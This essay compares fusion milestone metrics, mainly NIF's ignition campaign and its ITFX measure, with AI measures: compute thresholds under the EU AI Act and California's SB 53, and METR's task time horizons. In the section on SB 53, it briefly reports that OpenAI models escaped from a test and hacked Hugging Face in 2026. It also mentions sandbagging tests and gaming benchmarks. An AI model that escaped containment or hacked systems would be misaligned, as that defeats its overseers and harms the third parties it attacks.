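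Large machines take years to build, so money that arrived after 1973 may have come too late to meet a date in the 1970s. TFTR is a better test of whether a lack of money explains the missed predictions, because the government paid for it and Princeton built it. In 1979 officials expected it to reach breakeven, but its gain never passed 0.28. More money might have brought a larger successor sooner, but the officials were wrong about how TFTR itself would perform.

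The measurements from this period also show why researchers needed to consider density, temperature and confinement time together. Researchers achieved a high enough density for fusion in 1953 and a high enough temperature in 1962, and Soviet scientists announced an unusually long confinement time in 1969. Each result was an advance that an official could have presented as a sign that fusion was close. But Lawson's condition requires all three at once, and no machine had achieved that.

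GAO recommended that the Energy Department describe fusion as a long-term option with unknown potential. The department agreed that fusion was long-term but wanted any description to also mention its high potential payoff. About a year later, Congress passed the Act, which called for a demonstration plant at the end of the century.

### The National Ignition Campaign

NIF had far more support than TFTR's planned successors. Its main purpose was to help maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions, so the weapons budget paid for it. Construction took 12 years, and the cost rose from $1.2 billion to $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *LLNL’s laser fusion facility complete, but will it work?* (2009).

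Livermore and its partners planned to begin trying for ignition in 2010. That year, independent experts thought the first attempt was unlikely to succeed, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*. The campaign's formal goal was to demonstrate ignition "if possible" by the end of September 2012, according to Livermore's *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*. The team spent about half of the three years after NIF opened installing and testing equipment, which left less time for ignition experiments. NIF cautioned on its public *Frequently Asked Questions* page that an exact date was difficult to predict. But AIP's FYI later reported that supporters had given "virtual assurances" of ignition when the facility opened in 2009.

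### How the campaign measured its distance from ignition

Fusion yield alone is a poor guide to how close a laser experiment is to ignition, because as an implosion improves, the yield rises slowly until the fuel is almost ready to ignite and then jumps by orders of magnitude. The campaign therefore used the experimental ignition threshold factor, or ITFX, which *Performance metrics for Inertial Confinement Fusion implosions* (Spears, Glenzer and colleagues, 2011) describes in detail.

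ITFX combines two measurements of the neutrons that leave the fuel. The neutron yield is the total number of neutrons, and it shows how much fusion took place. The down-scattered ratio shows how tightly the implosion has compressed the fuel. Some neutrons hit nuclei on their way out and lose energy, and this happens more often in highly compressed fuel. The ratio compares the number of these slowed neutrons with the number that escape without a collision. The formula is:

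ITFX = (neutron yield / reference yield) × (down-scattered ratio / 0.07)^2.3

Doubling the neutron yield doubles ITFX, while doubling the down-scattered ratio multiplies it by about five.

The team designed the measure for capsules that could not ignite. They replaced most of the deuterium in the fuel with ordinary hydrogen, so that a capsule produced enough neutrons to measure but too little fusion to heat itself noticeably. With so little self-heating, they could see how well the laser had squeezed the fuel. The reference yield depends on the fuel mixture and was 1.8 × 10¹⁴ neutrons for fuel with 2% deuterium.

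Spears and colleagues set the scale by simulating about 1,000 diluted capsules, each with a matching capsule of normal deuterium-tritium fuel. They looked for the measurements on a diluted capsule that best predicted the yield of its match, and chose the reference values so that an ITFX of 1 corresponded to a yield of 1 megajoule, a little over half the energy of NIF's laser. The prediction was imperfect even in the simulations, where a capsule with an ITFX of 1 had a 50% chance of exceeding 1 megajoule.

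After the team set the scale, it could measure ITFX with neutron detectors alone. Errors in the simulations could still put the threshold in the wrong place, but they could not affect the detector readings.

### Ten months before the deadline

ITFX rose nearly 60-fold over the first 13 experiments with frozen fuel layers. Some of the early improvement came from keeping frost off the windows where the laser beams entered the target. But Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* (2011) reported that, ten months before the deadline, the best value was still only about 10% of the requirement. Steven Koonin, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, who had been reviewing the campaign regularly, noted that ITFX had risen fivefold since June. He warned, however, that ignition by the deadline was not certain and suggested thinking about a "Plan B".

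Progress then slowed. *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* (Lindl, Moses and colleagues, 2012), written by a group that included the campaign's leaders, put ITFX at about 0.08 in 2011 and about 0.1 by March 2012. That was a rise of about 25% in six months, but the campaign needed a tenfold rise in the six months it had left.

By 2012 the team had almost solved the compression problem, but the fuel was still producing far too little fusion. The fuel's areal density, which is its density multiplied by its thickness, had reached about 85% of the design value. The down-scattered ratio is proportional to areal density. If it too was at 85% of its reference value, an ITFX of 0.1 means that the neutron yield was only about 15% of what it should have been.

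In late 2011 the best experiments produced only 20% of the yield that simulations predicted, even after researchers had adjusted the simulations to fit other measurements. In May 2012 Lindl and colleagues still found yields three to five times lower than predicted. Crandall's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012) notes that the most advanced simulations had predicted that these designs would ignite, or at least heat themselves substantially. The laser was driving the capsules less efficiently than expected, and material from the capsule wall was mixing with the fuel and cooling it.

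Lindl and colleagues objected that ITFX alone understated their progress. The newer implosions had reached a higher pressure with less laser power, so the team still had power in reserve. Edward Moses, who ran NIF, later emphasised pressure too, saying in Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012) that the team was "only a factor of two in pressure away" from the point where self-heating should begin to appear. That figure isn't comparable with the factor of ten in ITFX, which measures the distance to ignition. Self-heating becomes important well before then, at an ITFX of about 0.3 to 0.5. The reserve power was a reasonable basis for expecting improvement, but the ITFX readings did not yet show it.

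Crandall asked a group of external reviewers to estimate the chance of ignition at NIF by the end of December 2012, three months after the official deadline. None thought it likely, and their combined judgement was "highly unlikely". They had a recent series of measurements to go on, and they were right. Several still expected NIF to ignite within a few years, which proved too optimistic. For that forecast, they had to guess how quickly the team would solve problems that nobody yet understood.

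### Was the deadline reasonable?

A second review panel, led by Alvin Trivelpiece, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, urged the government to continue the experiments. The panel said it was often unrealistic to expect discovery science to deliver a particular result by a set time and at a set cost. Moses agreed that scientists do not normally work this way, and Koonin had also been frustrated that the government was holding a research project to a firm timetable.

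Researchers cannot schedule the solution to a problem they have not yet found. But the schedule did have a basis, which was the assumption that the simulations would be a good guide to ignition, according to Christopher Deeney, an official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which funds NIF. He said in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012) that NIF would have ignited if the simulations had been accurate. The low ITFX readings showed that this assumption was failing while the team still had time to change its plans.

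More money would not have fixed the simulations by September. The government was spending $109 million a year on the ignition campaign, on top of the cost of running NIF, and ignition experiments took up about 80% of the laser's time. The laser had exceeded its design energy of 1.8 megajoules, and reviewers praised the targets and instruments. The campaign lacked an adequate understanding of the implosion, and extra funding could have improved that understanding only by paying for more experiments and more time.

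The campaign ended on schedule without ignition. The researchers had come about 100 times closer to ignition but were still a factor of ten away. NNSA then assigned more than half of NIF's experiments to other work, mainly on nuclear weapons, and told the ignition team to investigate what had gone wrong.

### From failure to ignition

The final review of the campaign, in December 2012, found too many uncertainties to predict whether NIF's approach would ever work. Nuclear News (2013) reports that the team had met, or nearly met, its targets for the implosion's speed, its shape, the compressibility of the fuel and the amount of mixing. But it did so in different experiments, and ignition required all four at once. Similarly, researchers in the 1960s had reached the necessary density and temperature, but not in the same plasma.

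In 2010 Livermore presented a plan for laser fusion power called LIFE, with a demonstration reactor in the 2020s and a commercial one in the 2030s. NIF was supposed to ignite first, so the LIFE schedule also became impossible when NNSA postponed any new ignition effort until at least 2015.

In 2016 NNSA published a new review that considered whether NIF could achieve ignition rather than when it would. According to the review, no known target design would guarantee ignition at NIF, and the simulations did not include all the necessary physics. The review, as quoted in Physics World, also criticized the campaign's managers for trying to "circumvent problems" instead of understanding them. NNSA's new goal was to determine by 2020 whether NIF could achieve ignition at all.

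Stephen Bodner, a former director of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would prevent NIF from compressing its fuel evenly enough. He told AIP's FYI that the review had vindicated him. Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* also described the chances of ignition at any laser facility as dwindling.

Meanwhile, yields at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) kept rising. *Achieving a burning plasma on the National Ignition Facility Laser* (Callahan, 2021) gives 2.5 kilojoules for the ignition campaign and 25 kilojoules for the next series of experiments, in which the team changed the laser pulse to make the implosion more stable. According to Physics World, NIF reached 54 kilojoules in 2017 and was regularly producing about 100 kilojoules by 2020. NIF achieved ignition in August 2021, with a yield of 1.35 megajoules, and a gain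 above 1 in December 2022.

Extending the trend in earlier yields would not have predicted these dates. Between 2017 and 2020, the yield roughly doubled. At that rate NIF would have needed more than a decade to match its laser energy of about 1.9 megajoules, but it did so within two years. *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion*, in Physics Today, reports that the August 2021 experiment produced about eight times the previous record of 170 kilojoules. The underlying improvement was much smaller, as a later measure related to ITFX, which combines the energy and pressure of the fuel's hot centre, had risen by only about 35%. Spears and colleagues had described this sudden jump a decade earlier, and it is the reason to track the fuel's condition as well as its output.

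A better measure would still not have given the exact date. The position of the threshold was uncertain, and an LLNL chart that uses the later measure labels the ignition boundary as uncertain. Forecasters would also have needed to know how quickly researchers would find improvements, which they could not have learned from measurements of the latest experiment.

ITFX was therefore more useful as a warning than as a forecast. Ten months before the deadline, it showed that the campaign was in serious trouble, although the simulations had predicted success. It could not show when NIF would ignite, and it gave no reason to think that NIF never would. People who read the shortfall that way were wrong, because NIF ignited in 2021. The ITFX threshold came from the same kind of simulation that had overestimated the experiments' performance. That mattered less when the reading was a tenth of the requirement,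 because a moderate error in the threshold would not have closed the gap, but a reading of 0.9 would have been much harder to interpret.

### Fusion dates and milestones today

Fusion organisations still announce dates. The international tokamak ITER had planned to produce its first plasma in 2025 and to begin using deuterium and tritium in 2035. In 2024 the ITER Organization proposed a new schedule, with research operations starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. Its main physics target, a scientific gain of 10, did not change, so an observer can still say exactly what ITER has to achieve.

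Private companies promise electricity sooner. Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft in 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems said in 2024 that it would build a plant in Virginia and deliver power in the early 2030s. Neither company had reached a scientific gain of 1 when it made its promise. Their dates depend on machines whose performance nobody has yet measured, though they could still be right, since a new machine can bring a large improvement at once.

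The US Energy Department has tried to tie funding to results. Its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program follows the model NASA used when it paid private companies to develop cargo spacecraft for the International Space Station. Each fusion company agrees on technical and business milestones with the department, spends its own money to reach them, and receives a fixed payment for each one after the department confirms the result. In 2023 the department chose eight companies, including Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and committed $46 million for the first 18 months.

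This protects the government from paying for a missed target, and it gives companies a reason to define their targets precisely. But not every milestone measures how close a company is to fusion power. The early milestones included preliminary designs and technology plans for pilot plants. Experts have to judge these because no instrument can measure them. A company could complete such a design on time and still be far from breakeven.

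The payments are also small compared with private investment such as Helion's $1.5 billion. A company that misses a milestone loses only the payment and can keep its announced date for a power plant.

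## Training compute, the one physical quantity available for AI

Training compute is the one physical quantity in AI that anyone can count in the same way for every model. It is the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Laws in the European Union and California use a number of operations as the threshold for extra safety duties. However, training compute measures the effort that goes into a model, and every year that effort has become a less reliable guide to what the model can do.

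### Counting the operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A language model learns from text in small pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. For every token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

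Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. If the developer has 16,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and utilisation is 40%, the cluster does 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and would take about 65 days to train the model. The European Commission's guidance covers both methods, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

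Deciding which work belongs in the total is harder. Developers often train a model on text written by another model, and generating that text also takes computing power. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as initial training, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, published by the research group Epoch AI with writers from Google DeepMind. The EU counts this work, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not.

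In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Rules usually leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A regulator who looked only at that total would have badly underestimated what the student could do.

### Why regulators chose compute

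A developer has to reserve thousands of chips for a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use before the model exists. Regulators can therefore ask for safety measures in advance. Fusion researchers, by contrast, learn the triple product of an experiment only after carrying it out.

Epoch AI adds that auditors can check training compute afterwards and compare it across companies. Training compute also avoids two problems with capability tests. It cannot saturate, because a count of operations has no maximum, and a model cannot lower it by underperforming on a test.

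### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission uses 10²³ training operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes that amount as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. By the formula above, that dataset would contain about 17 trillion tokens.

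The safety threshold is 100 times higher, at 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of expecting to reach it, and explain how it estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The model in the example would pass the threshold on about the 18th day of training, but its developer would have expected this from the start.

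The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its parameter count or dataset size, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations*.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a transparency report and notify the state of safety incidents, normally within 15 days, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

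California's legislature made the compute threshold more important and harder to change while revising the bill. According to a September 2025 analysis by a State Assembly committee, amendments excluded all models below the threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million.

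In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold of SB 53, the state's first AI safety law. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

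In November, California's government recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These proposals, set out in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), are not yet law. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

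### Compute resembles laser energy

In fusion, the closest counterpart to training compute is laser energy. Researchers use laser energy to bring the fuel to the condition that the Lawson parameter describes.

Between the end of NIF's ignition campaign in 2012 and its record experiment in April 2025, the fusion energy rose more than 3,000-fold while the laser energy rose by less than a sixth. Most of the improvement came from better capsules and laser pulses and a better understanding of the implosion, which laser energy does not measure.

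Laser energy still matters, since NIF could not have ignited its fuel with the 1,000 joules that John Nuckolls once thought would be enough. Training compute matters in the same way, since Bengio and colleagues find that using more of it for initial training continues to improve models.

AI also has no equivalent of Lawson's calculation, since nobody has derived the figures of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations from the abilities that would make a model dangerous. Epoch AI says the relationship between compute and capability lacks a robust empirical foundation.

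### What a fixed threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a single capability scale and estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Their estimate is higher than earlier ones, so the table also shows results for a threefold yearly improvement.

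| Time from now | Operations needed, sixfold a year | Operations needed, threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

After about 15 months at the sixfold rate, a developer could match a model trained at California's threshold while staying below the EU's. At the threefold rate, this would take about 25 months. The 16,000 chips in the earlier example would need about six months for 10²⁶ operations but only five days for 2.8 × 10²⁴, so many more organisations could afford the training.

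These figures may overstate how quickly small developers can catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore not apply to much smaller ones.

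Regulators would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering models of the same ability. But even a fixed threshold covers more models over time, because developers also spend more on training. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed such a threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI separately concludes that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise the threshold.

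Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on the rule's purpose. If they want to examine only the most advanced models, they should raise it as the frontier moves. If they are worried about a particular danger, such as a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, they should lower it, because that help is just as dangerous when it comes from a model trained with less compute. The findings in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation.

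### Frontier models below California's threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations in training. That is below California's compute threshold. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

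According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), the company later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The models were therefore below 10²⁶ even with that later stage of training counted. A commenter noted that "most" leaves room for exceptions and thought Anthropic's largest models had probably used more.

Kaplan's statement shows that a model can be among the most capable in the world without qualifying as a frontier model under California's SB 53. It does not show that Anthropic is exempt, because a single model above the threshold is enough to bring a developer under the law. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, so it could still cover models that fall below California's.

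The post raised a greater concern about proposals for international agreements, many of which rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Some assume that a cluster too small to monitor is also too small to train a dangerous model. If frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, inspectors may have to monitor many smaller clusters as well.

Kaplan also said that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had usually been too high. Outsiders can apply the formulas above only if they know the model's size and training data, or the chips and time the developer used. Companies rarely publish these details, so a regulator has to rely on the developer's own figures or demand an audit. The lack of public data also makes it hard to forecast capabilities from compute.

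### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI. Developers now also make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers.

Reinforcement learning can bring large gains with relatively little compute. OpenAI probably built o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also spent longer on each answer. Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed the score very little.

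DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning with about a fifth of the compute it had used for pretraining. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. In the EU, as a guideline, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company that made an improvement as large as R1-Zero's with the same fraction of the original compute would stay below that threshold.

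Pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, can also be a misleading guide to capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this loss, which is closer than compute to a measurement of the model itself. Kaplan objected that it ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists GPT-4o and o1 with the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on a composite capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

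Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A compute threshold that covered only pretraining would create the same incentive. Counting all the operations removes that loophole, but it still gives equal weight to operations in pretraining and reinforcement learning, even if one kind adds far more to the model's ability.

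Models also use computing power every time they answer, and the training total doesn't include it. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first works through 100,000 tokens of intermediate steps, it uses about 100 times as much and may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong. Tools can also improve a model after training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes Claude a much better programmer by giving it access to external tools and databases. Two users of the same model may therefore get quite different abilities, depending on their budget and software.

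### Compute as a first filter

Supporters can defend compute thresholds even if compute is only a rough measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that larger training runs have produced more capable models, and that many of the new capabilities can cause harm as well as good. They recommend updating the thresholds over time and combining them with other metrics. On this view, regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, then use tests to determine what safeguards each model needs. Epoch AI also considers this use of compute reasonable, because it expects new frontier abilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute.

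Laser energy could have served the same purpose in fusion. Nobody needed to check a 1,000-joule laser for ignition, but a two-megajoule laser was worth watching closely even in the years when it failed to ignite its fuel.

A filter of this kind works best for the largest training runs, where a developer may produce abilities that no earlier model had. The developer can estimate the compute in advance, and if the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has only run an unnecessary evaluation. The filter works much less well for models that reach known dangerous abilities with little compute, through better algorithms, distillation or reinforcement learning. If such a model falls below the threshold, the law may not require anyone to test it.

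The EU has a partial remedy that SB 53 lacks: the Commission can designate models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But someone must first notice that such a model is unusually capable, which may require the same tests that the threshold is meant to trigger. A lower threshold would catch more of these models automatically, but at a sixfold annual improvement in efficiency, a tenfold reduction would offset only about 15 months of progress.

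## Measuring AI by the length of task it can complete

Training compute measures what goes into a model, so regulators still need a way to measure what the model can do. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a human.

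A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. AI models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

### From task lengths to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the model has to pick out the shell script from a list of four files, which takes a person three seconds. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a program that converts data from one format to another. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. Software scores the answers.

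The researchers then timed people on most of the tasks. They recruited professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and recorded more than 800 attempts, which took over 2,500 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves.

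Each model attempts each task about eight times, with scaffolding that gives it tools. Success rates generally fall as tasks get longer. The researchers describe this fall with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers choose the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives ½, so h is the 50% time horizon.

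The table shows an example with invented numbers, in which the best fit is h = 60 minutes and β = 1.

| Task length | Successes in 10 attempts | Probability from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 1 / (1 + 15/60) = 80% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 1 / (1 + 60/60) = 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 1 / (1 + 240/60) = 20% |

This model has a 50% time horizon of one hour and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The curve also covers task lengths that the model never attempted, and puts its chance of completing a two-hour task at 33%. Real results are much more scattered than the curve.

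A 50% success rate at a given task length can include tasks that a model always completes and others that it always fails. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

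### The trend and its revisions

The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, reached 110 minutes. The 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate.

In January 2026 METR revised the measurement. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also corrected tasks that were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. The table shows how the doubling time changed.

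| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The time horizon grows nearly sevenfold a year with a doubling time of 131 days, but less than fivefold with one of 165 days. Both figures were based on mostly the same models, so the difference came largely from the choice of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

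Wurzel and Hsu's revised method changed both NIF's results and its ignition threshold, but METR's time horizon has no threshold to adjust when METR changes its tasks.

METR added models to the chart until May 2026, when it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that METR found some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

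### Similarities to the triple product

The time horizon is the AI measure most like the triple product, because it puts systems from different years on one scale. An ordinary benchmark cannot do this for long. GPT-2 would score near zero on a test hard enough for a 2026 model, and the newer model would score near 100% on a test suited to GPT-2. GPT-2's time horizon is two seconds, while METR measured that of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 at about 12 hours, roughly 20,000 times longer.

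The unit is also easy to understand, since most people have some idea of what a colleague can do in an hour. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common currency for very different kinds of tasks, but notes that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI varies. AI models fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, yet can quickly finish other work that would take a person an extremely long time.

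The biggest difference from the triple product is that nobody has done a calculation like Lawson's to find a dangerous time horizon. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as a level worth forecasting, partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. They could not rule out that an AI with a one-month horizon would be able to cause catastrophic harm. That concern is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about what a month of work might include.

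The tasks also cover only some of the dangers in companies' safety policies. Software and machine learning tasks are relevant to automating AI research, and METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks. But a long time horizon on these tasks does not show whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

Results from one field do not carry over reliably to another. According to a note on limitations by one of the paper's main authors, published by METR (2026), time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but they are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. The same note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

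In some fields, how long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. METR found only a weak connection between the two in tasks about understanding video. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. According to METR's note, the reason is still unknown.

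Even within software, equal steps on METR's chart do not represent equal amounts of progress. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours would take, although both are tenfold increases.

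Nguyen and Fithian's method is better than METR's at predicting results on tasks it was not fitted to. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that longer tasks may not follow the pattern of current ones, so a future doubling could be unusually easy or hard.

### How much the numbers depend on METR's choices

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a company had promised to add safeguards at an eight-hour time horizon, this result would not have settled whether the model had reached that threshold. In METR's note, the author had "no idea" whether the true figure for the previous model, Opus 4.5, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

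The interval mainly reflects the small number of tasks. In March 2026, METR examined other choices that could have changed the result. The table shows their effects on the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6. Where an effect is given as a range, it applies to recent models in general.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only the private tasks | 40% lower, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
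| Correct for noise in task lengths | 36% lower, at 7 hours 38 minutes, but very uncertain |
| Use a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Count no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower |

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could in principle train a model on them. Leaving them out makes little difference to the 50% time horizon of most models, but it lowers Opus 4.6's a lot. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Even so, the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about 2025, when the best models' time horizons were moving through the range from one to four hours and the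 suite had just 14 tasks of that length.

Task lengths are noisy because people work at very different speeds. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors inflate the time horizons of the best models, because the tasks that appear longest are more likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated. METR had timed people successfully on only five of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more.

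Because of the curve METR fits, a model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The failures on short tasks had made the curve too shallow, so it reached 50% at too long a task length. The triple product cannot fall this way, because raising any of its three factors always raises the product.

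The required success rate matters even more. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% time horizon. Some jobs would only be given to an AI that succeeds more than 98% of the time, but METR cannot measure a 99% time horizon. That would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty.

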